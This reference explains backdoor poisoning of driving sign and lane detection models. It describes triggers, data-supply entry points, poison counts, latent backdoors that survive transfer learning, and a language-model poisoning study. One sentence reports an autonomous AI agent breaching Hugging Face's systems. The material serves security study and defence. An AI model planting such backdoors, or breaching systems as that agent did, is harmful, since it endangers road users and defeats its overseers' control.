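# Backdoor triggers on road signs, cones and lane markings in driving perception

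## What a road trigger is and how driving systems read signs and lanes

A backdoor in a driving model is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only while a chosen object or pattern, the trigger, is in view. On the road the trigger is something physical, such as a sticker on a sign or a pair of traffic cones beside a lane line. In the best-known case, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019) trained a sign-recognition model on tampered data, then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. On stop signs without a note, it did about as well as a model trained on untampered data, getting 87.8% right against 89.7%.

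Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means altering the training images or their annotations so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. An annotation is the correct answer attached to an image, such as a sign's class or the points along a lane line. Gu and colleagues pasted a trigger onto copies of training images and changed the annotation from "stop" to "speed limit". The network learned the false rule about yellow squares because training adjusts its weights to fit whatever pairs of images and answers it receives.

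To explain why this works, they describe two networks side by side. One classifies the sign, the other looks only for the trigger, and a final layer lets the second overrule the first. A real attacker cannot bolt on a second network, since the developer has usually fixed the architecture, so the tampered training has to find weights with which a single network does both jobs. In symbols, let $F^{*}$ be the honestly trained model and $F^{adv}$ the tampered one. The attacker wants

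$$\mathcal{A}(F^{adv}, D_{valid}) \geq a^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad F^{adv}(x) = l(x) \neq F^{*}(x) \text{ for every image } x \text{ with the trigger.}$$

The tampered model must meet two conditions. It must reach the developer's target accuracy, $a^{*}$, on the developer's own test images, and it must give the attacker's chosen answer, $l(x)$, for any image with the trigger, instead of the answer an untampered model would give.

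Researchers report three figures for such an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered, clean accuracy is how well the model does on images without the trigger, and attack success rate is how often the model gives the attacker's output when the trigger is there. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used traffic cones as the trigger and reached an attack success rate of about 96% with a poisoning rate under 3%. A higher poisoning rate can raise the attack success rate but lower clean accuracy, as Gu and colleagues found in an experiment on handwritten digits.

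Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare, especially for lanes. An attack on a sign classifier succeeds if the model gives the attacker's class, but a lane model gives positions, so researchers have to decide how large an error counts. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, counted an attack as successful if a simulated car drifted more than 0.735 metres within 2.5 seconds, which is far enough for a car in the middle of a 3.6-metre highway lane to touch the line within an average driver's reaction time. A study that scores the line the model draws in a single image may report the same success rate for attacks that are much less or much more dangerous.

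### Why ordinary testing misses it

Developers hold some images back from training and use this validation set to check the finished model. These images show ordinary roads without the trigger. Han and colleagues therefore chose a trigger that ordinary images were unlikely to contain, one upright cone and one fallen cone close together on the adjacent lane near the boundary. They searched common traffic datasets and could not find that arrangement. Even a validation set ten times as large would not reveal the backdoor unless it included the trigger.

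Accuracy on clean images also reveals little about whether a model has a backdoor. Gu and colleagues describe a buyer who accepts a model if it meets an accuracy target, which might come from experience, a simpler model trained in-house or a contract. The buyer has no backdoor-free version of the same model for comparison, and even that comparison might not reveal the backdoor. Another of their backdoored models, with a picture of a flower as its trigger, classified 89.9% of clean stop signs correctly, slightly more than the model without a backdoor.

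### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to fool an honestly trained model. Like a backdoor trigger, it can be a sticker on a sign, but the attacker needs less access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its terminology for attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), describes backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that requires control of both training data and test data. For a road trigger, that means tampering with the training and later putting the object in front of the camera. Someone making an adversarial example needs only the second step, but has to search for a pattern that works on a model they did not train.

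Finding an effective adversarial pattern can be difficult. Sato and Chen used an optimisation procedure to design patches disguised as dirty road repairs, 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long. When the procedure had full access to one lane model's internals, the patches reduced the model's accuracy on the lines of the car's own lane from 94% to 51%. When it could only submit images and see the model's outputs, accuracy fell to 87%. The same paper cites earlier work using a cruder method, in which a few small stickers on the road misled a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane.

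Patterns that fool one model often fail on another. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) built sign-hiding stickers using public models and tested them on four commercial vehicle models. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and vehicle. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

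That result is somewhat reassuring about adversarial stickers but not about backdoors, because it measures how well a pattern transfers to a model the attacker never touched. A backdoor attacker picks the object first and then trains the model to respond to it, so no transfer is needed and the object can be as ordinary as a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to survive even in models hardened against adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

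Lane models also make mistakes with no attacker involved. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested lane models on simulated shadows, reflections, tyre marks and similar illusions, and found that accuracy dropped by 5.27% on average. So a lane model's failure beside an odd object does not by itself show that the model has a backdoor. Stronger evidence would be that the model gives the same wrong output whenever the object is present, and that a model of the same design trained without tampering does not make the error.

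### From camera to sign

Traffic-sign recognition starts with a camera behind the windscreen. Wang and colleagues found evidence of such a system in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) describes two basic steps. Detection finds where a sign is in the image, and classification decides which sign it is. An experiment on photographs already cropped to the sign therefore tests only classification.

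A moving car adds a third task, tracking, which links the sign in one frame to the same sign in the next. As the car approaches, the sign's size and position in the image change faster and faster, so trackers that assume steady motion work poorly. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this by running two motion models together.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind that runs on a small computer in a car. Its detector finds candidate regions without classifying them. A tracker follows each region from frame to frame, and a classifier assigns it one of 41 sign types. The last stage takes the most common label among each tracked sign's five most recent classifications. Once that label has appeared often enough, with high enough average confidence, the system locks it and changes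 it only if there is strong contrary evidence. This last stage raised classification accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over treating each frame separately.

Under this design, a backdoor trigger that worked in only one frame would lose the vote. But if it worked for several frames in a row while the car was still some way off, it could establish the wrong label, which correct readings at closer range would then have to overturn. Mishra and colleagues also found that leading sign-recognition models lose 20 to 30 percentage points on a standard detection score when tested on video instead of still images. Attack success rates measured on stills may not carry over to video any better.

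A sign reading may go through further checks before it affects anything. A car with map data can compare the reading with the map's speed limit for that road, and many commercial systems store a sign's type and location until the car has passed it. The system may then show an icon on the dashboard, give a speed warning or change the car's speed.

### From camera to steering

A lane-detection model returns geometry. Han and colleagues write each lane boundary as a set of points, $l_i = \{p_1, \dots, p_m\}$, and the model's output as a list of such boundaries. Models arrive at that list in different ways, and researchers usually sort them into four families:

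- Segmentation models decide for every pixel whether it lies on a lane line, and a later step turns the marked pixels into curves.
- Row-wise classification models work along horizontal rows of the image and pick the likeliest position of each line in each row, which takes less computation.
- Anchor-based models start from preset straight lines and predict how far the real lane line departs from them.
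- Polynomial models output the coefficients of a curve, such as $x = ay^3 + by^2 + cy + d$, which is cheap to run but less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues add a fifth family, keypoint models, which find scattered points on the markings and then group them into lines. Choosing a particular family does not rule out a backdoor. Han and colleagues designed their poisoned images without assuming any particular type of model, and the attack worked on all four types they tried.

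*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) describes how OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, uses lane lines to steer. Twenty times a second, a model detects the lines in a camera frame. In the paper's simulation, the software then projects the lines from the camera's perspective into a view from above and averages the left and right boundaries to get a centre line. OpenPilot's own model also predicts a driving path directly, and the software blends that path with the centre line. A controller uses the desired path, the current speed and the current steering angle to choose a new steering angle. The last module sends steering commands to the car 100 times a second and limits how much the angle can change.

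The centre line is the average of the two boundaries, $c = (l + r)/2$, where $l$ and $r$ are their sideways positions, so an error of $d$ in one boundary moves the centre by $d/2$. To move the centre by the 0.735 metres in Sato and Chen's earlier criterion, a trigger would have to shift one boundary by 1.47 metres, or both by 0.735. These figures are rough because they assume that the car follows the centre line exactly, which the cap on steering prevents at first. Errors also feed back, because a car that has drifted gets a different view in the next frame. A closed-loop test includes this feedback by letting the model's output steer the vehicle, and an open-loop test leaves it out.

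### Assistance, automation and single-model systems

How much a wrong reading matters depends partly on whether a person is supervising. The engineering body SAE International defines the standard levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). At Levels 1 and 2, the system supports the driver, who must supervise continually and intervene when needed. Level 1 covers steering or speed and Level 2 covers both, so lane centring combined with cruise control is Level 2. From Level 3 upward the system does the driving, under defined conditions at Levels 3 and 4 and in all conditions a human could handle at Level 5. The level depends on which feature is engaged, so one car can operate at different levels at different times. Features that only inform or warn the driver, such as a speed-limit icon, fall outside the scheme.

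Backdoors are a problem at Level 3 because a person has to take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction, and a model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence may not cause either. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to be watching the road and may notice the car leaving its lane.

All of this assumes separate modules that pass a sign class or a lane line from one to the next. Sato and Chen described that arrangement in 2022 as the industry standard, adopted for accountability and safety. Some newer systems go from camera to action in one model. Zhang and colleagues cover vision-language driving models, which take a sequence of camera frames and a text prompt and can return a driving decision. One of them, LMDrive, drives in closed-loop simulation. Such a model may never output a lane line or a sign class, so a tester would have to look for the backdoor in the steering and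 braking.

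## Tracing where poisoned data or weights could enter a driving model

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually has to change both the picture and its annotation. Han and colleagues, for example, pasted cones into road images and redrew a lane boundary so that it bent the wrong way. An annotator who can edit only the annotations has to find pictures that already contain the trigger, which would be hard with such a rare arrangement of cones. *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on an object detector, used a more common trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead, which appears in many street photographs.

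An attacker who can edit only the images needs a clean-annotation attack, in which each image still appears to match its annotation when a person inspects it. In *The Image Scaling Attack*, for example, Reif, Stolz and colleagues hid changes in sign images that show up only when the software shrinks the images. A supplier of finished weights has the most freedom, because it chose the training data and ran the training. So it makes sense to ask what each supplier can change and who would look at the result before it reached a car.

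### Annotation firms

Developers of driving systems commonly send their images to outside firms for annotation. Han and colleagues describe an attack that enters through a malicious annotation service or data vendor, and they assume the attacker has no control over training. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) lists nuScenes, Lyft Level 5 and PandaSet among the datasets annotated by specialist firms such as Scale AI. Annotating nuScenes took about 7,937 hours and cost $100,000, or under $13 an hour.

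The developer's own staff check as many of the results as they can afford to. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a large autonomous-vehicle development centre that sends short driving scenes to vendors and has expert auditors review the returned annotations. Reviewing every data point costs too much, so the team built a tool that learns from existing annotations which sizes and speeds are plausible, then ranks the doubtful cases for the auditors. In Lyft's public dataset, which a commercial vendor had annotated, the team found a number of errors, including a truck within 25 metres of the car that the annotators had missed. The 2024 survey lists Lyft's annotations among the high-quality ones, so even annotations considered good can contain such errors.

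A tool like this would probably miss poisoned data. It would flag a car annotated as moving at 300 miles an hour, but a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign has a valid label that is wrong only for that image.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an industry study that sorts annotation errors in automotive perception into 18 types, traces accuracy problems largely to unclear instructions. If that is right, someone who could edit the instructions might get many honest annotators to make the same mistake without touching the data.

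Some of these firms have had security lapses. In June 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reported that Scale AI had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. In April 2026, the training-data firm Mercor confirmed a breach. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the breach began with LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting software to AI services, in which hackers had planted code that stole login credentials. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

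As far as the two accounts go, neither case involved driving data, and both concerned exposure rather than altered annotations. They still matter for driving because a stolen login that lets someone copy a dataset may also let them change it.

### Footage from test cars and customers' cars

A developer with cars on the road continually collects new footage. Kang and colleagues describe a continuous cycle in which their organisation gathers data, has it annotated, retrains its models and puts them back on vehicles, and say other organisations do much the same. Automatic checks can pick out footage where the current model has probably made a mistake, so that annotators see it first.

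The developer's staff can alter this footage, and so can anyone who gets into the systems that carry it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists taking control of the data pipeline during collection as a poisoning method. People without access to the files can still put objects on the road, but that alone should not plant a backdoor. If someone stages a scene with two cones and the annotators mark the lanes correctly, the model learns to ignore the cones.

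Selecting footage by difficulty both hinders and helps an attacker. Annotators look harder at a strange scene than at an ordinary stretch of motorway, so they spot crude tampering more easily. But strange scenes make up a larger share of the training set than of everyday driving, so an attacker whose examples get past the annotators needs fewer of them in the raw footage.

The problem is worse when nobody annotates the footage. Some driving models learn by copying a human driver, an approach called behavioural cloning, and the driver's recorded actions serve as the annotations. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack that added a small coloured square to 5% of the frames in which the recorded action was "gas". The attack left the recorded actions unchanged, so an auditor comparing them with the frames would find no errors. The model still learned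 to associate the square with accelerating. A 5-by-5-pixel square worked about as well as much larger ones, while a patch of random noise gave weaker and less reliable control.

This was a digital edit, so the attacker would need access to the recordings. Getting the same effect from the roadside would mean putting a chosen object in view of many cars as their drivers speed up, which sounds hard to do in secret.

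### Public driving datasets

The maintainers of a public dataset can alter it before release, and anyone who controls a copy that others download can alter that copy afterwards. Having thousands of users is not much of a safeguard, because researchers keep finding errors in datasets that people have used for years.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four well-known datasets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, with at least 11 people judging each object. The number of annotated objects rose 60% in KITTI, a long-established street-scene dataset, from 39,597 to 63,348, and 5.1% in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure overstates how many objects were missed, because the new count includes small or hidden objects and areas that the original annotators had marked for exclusion. When the researchers kept only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed,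 they found 961 missing objects in KITTI (2.4% of the original total) and 479 with the wrong class (1.2%).

These are honest, random mistakes, and they do not create a backdoor because nothing ties them to a trigger. The audit does suggest how hard poisoned annotations would be to notice. Wrong classes are rare, only about 0.1% in Cityscapes, so an attacker who relabelled 1% of the objects there would produce ten times the usual number of these errors. Leaving objects out would be much less conspicuous, since missing annotations are the most common honest error when all objects are counted. Some lane attacks aim for omission. One of the three attacks in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the model report no lane lines at all.

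Datasets published as lists of image links have a different weakness, because users download the pictures themselves and the linked domains can expire. Whoever buys an expired domain can put any picture at the old address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) covers ten such datasets and reports that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets. The attacker could not change the captions, because these are part of the published list.

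The usual defence is for maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, for every picture. If someone swaps a picture, its hash no longer matches the published one, and users can reject it. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, those of six adopted such checks.

Sign and lane benchmarks are mostly fixed archives that a developer downloads whole, so buying a domain would not affect them in this way. Web images are more likely to affect a car through a general-purpose vision model that a driving developer has adapted. The developer may never have seen the list of images used to train it.

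### Generated training images

Developers can also train on pictures or video from a generative model. The people who built the generator or supplied its data can tamper with this material.

*BadDreamer* (2026) tested an attack on a world model, which predicts how a driving scene will develop. The trigger was a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, and the poisoned clips taught the model to predict a future without the rider. A separate module planned the car's path from that prediction, and it steered around an oncoming rider when the world model was untampered. With the backdoored model, the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time in the world model itself and 86.2% of the time in the planned path. Lookalikes set it off less often, but the rates were still substantial for a trigger meant to be specific, at 24.6% for a rider in blue and 31.4% for a yellow bicycle. The attack worked better with 5%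 of the clips poisoned than with 2.5%, and the planner's error on ordinary clips stayed about the same.

In this experiment, the planner used the world model's predictions directly. Saving generated clips and training a separate lane or sign model on them adds a step that might weaken the backdoor. A reviewer might not notice the problem in the clips, because a road with a missing rider looks like a normal road.

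### Downloaded weights

Many developers use transfer learning, in which they take a model that someone else has trained and retrain some or all of its layers for their own task. Reif and colleagues did this with a pre-trained object detector, teaching it to draw boxes around traffic signs. Transfer learning saves a lot of data and computing time, but the developer also starts with whatever the first trainer put into the weights.

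In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained pretrained weights from the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository for them, which had 39 models. Each model usually had a short GitHub page with a download address and sometimes a hash, while the weights were stored on other servers. An attacker could edit the Zoo's wiki to add a backdoored model, or change an existing entry to point to one and supply a matching hash. An attacker could also break into one of those servers and replace the file, or swap it during the download if the connection was unencrypted.

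In these last two cases the hash would no longer match the file, but that helps only if someone checks it. Caffe's download script checked it, but people who downloaded the file by hand might not have. Twenty-two of the pages listed no hash. For one widely used model, Network in Network, the published hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues thought the author had probably updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. Conversion tools also carried the Zoo's models into TensorFlow, Keras and other frameworks, so a poisoned model could have spread well beyond Caffe's users.

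They recommended that repositories require digital signatures, which show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Nine years later, repositories are still a target. In June 2026, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw at Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models, that could let a malicious model run an attacker's code. The next month, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had breached the company's production systems. The breach does not by itself mean that anyone altered the models stored there, but a developer who downloaded weights at the time has good reason to compare them with a hash from the original publisher.

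The June flaw is a different problem from a road trigger. A scanner can look for malicious code in a model file, but a backdoor is spread through the same weights that make the model work, with nothing extra in the file. Hashes and signatures establish where a model came from, but they do not help if the publisher is the attacker or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The developer still has to decide whether to trust the source.

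### How many images an attacker would need

Han and colleagues altered between 20 and 100 (0.55% to 2.8%) of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a dataset mostly of highways. They measured how far the trigger changed the direction in which the model would send the car. Averaged over their four models, the change was about 21.5 degrees with 20 altered images and just under 24 with 100, against 1.5 for untampered models, so 20 images were enough to produce most of the effect. The test set had only 50 images with the trigger, so small differences between these figures mean little.

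Liao and colleagues altered 10% of the images in both TuSimple and CULane. CULane has about 88,000 training images and includes crowded urban scenes. The table shows, in rounded figures, what these shares would mean for larger datasets.

| Share altered | TuSimple (3,626) | CULane (88,000) | 1 million frames | 10 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 20 | 480 | 5,500 | 55,000 |
| 2.8% | 100 | 2,400 | 28,000 | 280,000 |
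| 10% | 363 | 8,800 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

A large training set gives some protection only if an attacker must poison a fixed share of it, because altering 100,000 frames unnoticed would be a large operation. If twenty images are enough regardless of the set's size, they would make up 0.002% of a million images, and a spot check would be unlikely to find them.

The best evidence that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean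 text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

They then continued training an existing model with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples the model had seen mattered far more than the rate. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned a finished model. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, so frequent retraining on clean data may give developers some protection.

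It is unclear whether this carries over to road images. A trigger phrase is the same string of characters every time, while a pair of cones looks different depending on distance, angle and light, so a vision model may need to see more examples. The driving experiments cannot settle the question, because Han and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images on only one dataset, and Liao and colleagues poisoned the same share, 10%, of two datasets. Liao and colleagues' attack succeeded less often on CULane than on the other dataset for all four models, despite having 24 times as many poisoned images. This is not clear evidence against a fixed count, because they attribute the difference to CULane's more complicated scenes, and the lane models were also less accurate there without any trigger.

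*CIS-BA* reports that attack success levels off above a poisoning rate of 0.9%, which would be 9,000 frames in a million. Carlini and colleagues cite attacks on uncurated web data that worked at rates as low as 0.001%, which would be ten frames in a million. A controlled test would train the same lane model on datasets of several sizes, each with the same 100 poisoned images, and check whether the backdoor weakens as the dataset grows.

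Until someone does that, it seems safer for an assessor to assume that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned images, and to ask whether any one supplier could alter a few hundred. Even if the attack needs a fixed share of the dataset, one person might be able to poison enough images. If annotation work is spread evenly, someone who does 0.55% of the hours handles about 0.55% of the images. On a project the size of nuScenes, that is 44 hours, or about one working week, and reaching 10% would take about five months. The annotator would still need images that contain the trigger, and the attack would be much harder if several people annotated each image.

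### Known cases

The evidence for backdoors in sign and lane models comes from experiments. Gu and colleagues, Han and colleagues and Liao and colleagues planted the backdoors they studied, and none of them describes finding one in a vehicle on sale. For web-scale data, Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real poisoning attack. They also checked whether anyone was exploiting expired domains in the datasets they studied, and reported that nobody was. One explanation they suggest for the lack of attacks is that researchers had mostly assumed an attacker could get into the training set and had not asked how.

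Insiders at annotation firms are harder to rule out. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but they add that researchers have studied the practical side of this less than the poisoning of public web pages.

The lack of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that someone would notice one. A backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no crash, and a triggered one may look like an ordinary misreading of a sign unless investigators examine the training data. Cases are also likely to be rare, because someone who wants to cause a single crash has much easier ways to do it than tampering with a dataset and waiting, possibly for years, for the model to reach the road. The effort makes more sense for an attacker who wants the same fault in many cars and has the patience and access to put it there.

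## Stickers on stop signs and whether the backdoor survives retraining

Developers often retrain a downloaded sign model before putting it in a car, so a backdoor in the weights may matter only if it survives retraining. Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a detector for US road signs, then retrained a backdoored detector on Swedish signs to see how much of the effect remained.

### Three stickers and six models

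The model was Faster R-CNN, a common object detector design. A stack of convolutional layers turns the image into a map of features such as edges and shapes. A small network uses that map to propose boxes that might contain a sign, and fully connected layers then assign each box to a type of sign or reject it.

The researchers sorted the dataset's 8,612 US images into three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. All speed limits shared one class, so the model could mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign but could not distinguish one speed limit from another.

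The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The researchers pasted them on digitally and scaled them to the sign, but did not tilt them to match the sign's angle because the annotations did not record it.

They trained two models for each of the three triggers, one per attack. In the single-target attack, they relabeled triggered stop signs as "speed limit". In the random-target attack, they gave each triggered sign a randomly chosen wrong class, aiming only to cause errors. The table shows the single-target results.

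| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untampered model) | not reported | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The overall averages are close to the untampered model's, so Gu and colleagues conclude that these models would pass validation. But the last column shows that all three backdoored models were worse at reading speed-limit signs, and the bomb model was 12 points worse. That may be because the tampered annotations had put stop signs into the speed-limit class and blurred its boundary. A developer who checked accuracy class by class might have noticed, though without an untampered model for comparison, the bomb model's 76.3% could look like an ordinary weakness.

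In the random-target attack with the yellow square, the model classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly but only 1.3% of triggered ones. Some of that loss occurred because the sticker hid part of the sign. Even the untampered model's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the square was present. Its accuracy fell most on speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 72.6%, perhaps because US signs carry the number in the lower half, where the square was placed.

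Covering the sign therefore accounts for about 8 of the 85 points that the random-target model lost. It cannot explain the single-target result either. The untampered model still classified 81.3% of stop signs correctly with the square on them, so it classified at most 18.7% as speed limits, compared with 90.3% for the backdoored model.

### One photograph of one sign

All of these figures come from triggers pasted into images. The physical check was the photograph of a stop sign with a real Post-it note, described at the start of this reference. The 95% confidence is the backdoored model's score for that one image, not the attack's success rate on real signs. Yao (2020) calls the test "a single experiment" in the doctoral dissertation *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*.

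The photograph shows that a model trained on flat, pasted squares can respond to a real piece of paper. It doesn't show how often that would happen at other distances, in other light or from a moving car. Gu and colleagues report only the backdoored model's output for this photograph, so there is no clean model's output to compare it with.

### Retraining the US model on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues compared the average activity in the last convolutional layer on clean and triggered signs to see how the backdoor worked inside the network. In the random-target model, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present. The location matters because developers who adapt a vision model often leave its convolutional layers unchanged. Gu and colleagues note that popular tutorials recommended this to save training time and cope with small datasets, and that one team had already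 built a sign detector this way.

The transfer test went as follows:

1. The attacker trains a US sign model on clean and triggered images and uploads it.
2. A developer downloads the model and keeps its convolutional layers exactly as they are.
3. The developer enlarges the last layer from three outputs to five, for the Swedish classes (information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other), and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.
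4. The researchers test the result on Swedish signs with and without the trigger, and compare it with a Swedish model built in the same way from an untampered US model.

They then tried to strengthen the backdoor before the upload by multiplying the input weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons by up to 100.

| Swedish model built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
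| Untampered US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, neurons amplified 10 times | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Gu and colleagues state in their abstract that the trigger makes the retrained model 25% worse on average. That figure appears to be the gap on triggered signs between the untampered model (70.2%) and the model amplified 20 times (45.1%). Without amplification the gap is 8.6 points. Amplification also reduced clean accuracy by more than the 3% they mention. The amplified model scored 68.3% on clean signs, 4.4 points below the untampered model and 6.6 below the backdoored model without amplification. A developer with no other model for comparison might still have accepted it.

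The results also differ between classes, which the averages don't show. On warning signs, the untampered model fell from 68.1% to 50.8% under the trigger, and the backdoored model without amplification fell from 63.5% to 40.9%. Most of the backdoored model's drop on that class would have happened with any sticker of that size.

After retraining, the trigger still reduced accuracy, but the attacker could not choose which wrong sign the model would report, so the attack is poorly suited to making a particular stop sign read as a speed limit. Retraining the fully connected layers from scratch erased any link between the trigger and a particular class. The trigger neurons in the frozen layers still fired, but they had been almost inactive on the clean Swedish images, so the new layers had probably never learned how to use their signal. This would explain why amplifying those neurons caused more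 errors.

### Latent backdoors

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, designed an attack that lets the attacker's choice of which wrong sign the model reports survive transfer learning. They call the downloaded model the teacher and the developer's adapted model the student. Their "latent" backdoor targets a class that the teacher does not yet have, such as a US stop sign in a model trained on German signs.

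An ordinary backdoor ties the trigger to an output class, and that tie runs through the last layers, which the developer replaces. A latent backdoor ties the trigger to the internal features that the target class produces partway through the network. The attacker adjusts the teacher's weights until any image with the trigger looks, at a chosen layer $K_t$, almost the same as a real stop sign. In symbols, the training minimises

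$$J = \ell(y, F(x)) + \lambda \, D\big(F^{K_t}(x_{\text{trigger}}),\ \phi\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the image $x$ with its correct class $y$. In the second term, $F^{K_t}(x_{\text{trigger}})$ is the features a triggered image produces at layer $K_t$, and $\phi$ is the typical features of the target class. $D$ measures the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker then restores the teacher's original output layer, so the released model has no "stop" class.

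The developer unknowingly completes the backdoor by training the student on clean photographs. Once the student learns to classify those features as "stop", it gives every image with the trigger the same label. This works whatever the later layers learn, as long as the developer includes the target class and leaves the first $K_t$ layers unchanged. Attackers can improve their chances by recommending which layers to freeze, as honest publishers do. Yao and colleagues cite tutorials from Google and Facebook that suggested retraining only the last layer.

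#### The traffic-sign test

For signs, the teacher was an eight-layer network trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of cropped sign photographs in 43 classes. The student learned 17 types of US sign from about 3,650 images in LISA, another public dataset. The researchers froze the six convolutional layers and retrained the two fully connected ones.

The attacker had 50 images of the target class, a randomly chosen US sign class, and no access to the student's training data. After transfer, the student classified every triggered image as the target class. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a student of an untampered teacher. With only one image of the target class, the attack succeeded 70.1% of the time on average over 20 runs.

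Yao and colleagues then replaced the dataset's target images with their own phone photographs of US stop signs. The attack success rate was again 100%, or 67.1% with a single photograph. Only the attacker's examples of stop signs came from the street, although they present this as a real-world attack. The trigger was still a square of edited pixels covering 4% of the image, in the bottom right corner. Yao later acknowledged that assuming digital triggers was unrealistic, and that almost all earlier work had also assumed them.

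With "stop" as the target, the car misreads other signs as stop signs, so the danger is that it brakes suddenly beside a speed-limit sign. Yao's dissertation introduces the same experiment with the example of a stop sign misread as a speed limit, which this test did not cover. The method could probably cause that error too, since the target class in the LISA test was random, but the attacker would have to collect pictures of speed-limit signs in advance.

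The attacker has to compute a trigger pattern that suits the teacher. On the sign task, 100 randomly generated patterns all succeeded less than 20% of the time, and plain white, yellow or blue squares stayed below 5.5%, so a Post-it note would almost certainly fail here. The camera also has to pick up enough of the pattern. When Yao and colleagues blurred the images in a face-recognition version of the attack, its success rate fell faster than the model's clean accuracy. But blur strong enough to push the success rate under 20% also left clean accuracy below 65%, so a little blur from distance or motion may not stop the attack.

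### Retraining every layer

Both transfer attacks on signs depend on layers that the developer leaves frozen. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of retraining such layers on their 16-layer face model, with the latent backdoor at layer 14. Retraining any layer before layer 14 in the student model reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

They did not report this test for signs, but they could not plant an effective sign backdoor in any layer before the last convolutional one. Retraining some of the convolutional layers as well would therefore probably remove it. Retraining more layers takes more data, though. On the face task, with a fixed training set, clean accuracy fell as they retrained more of the student model.

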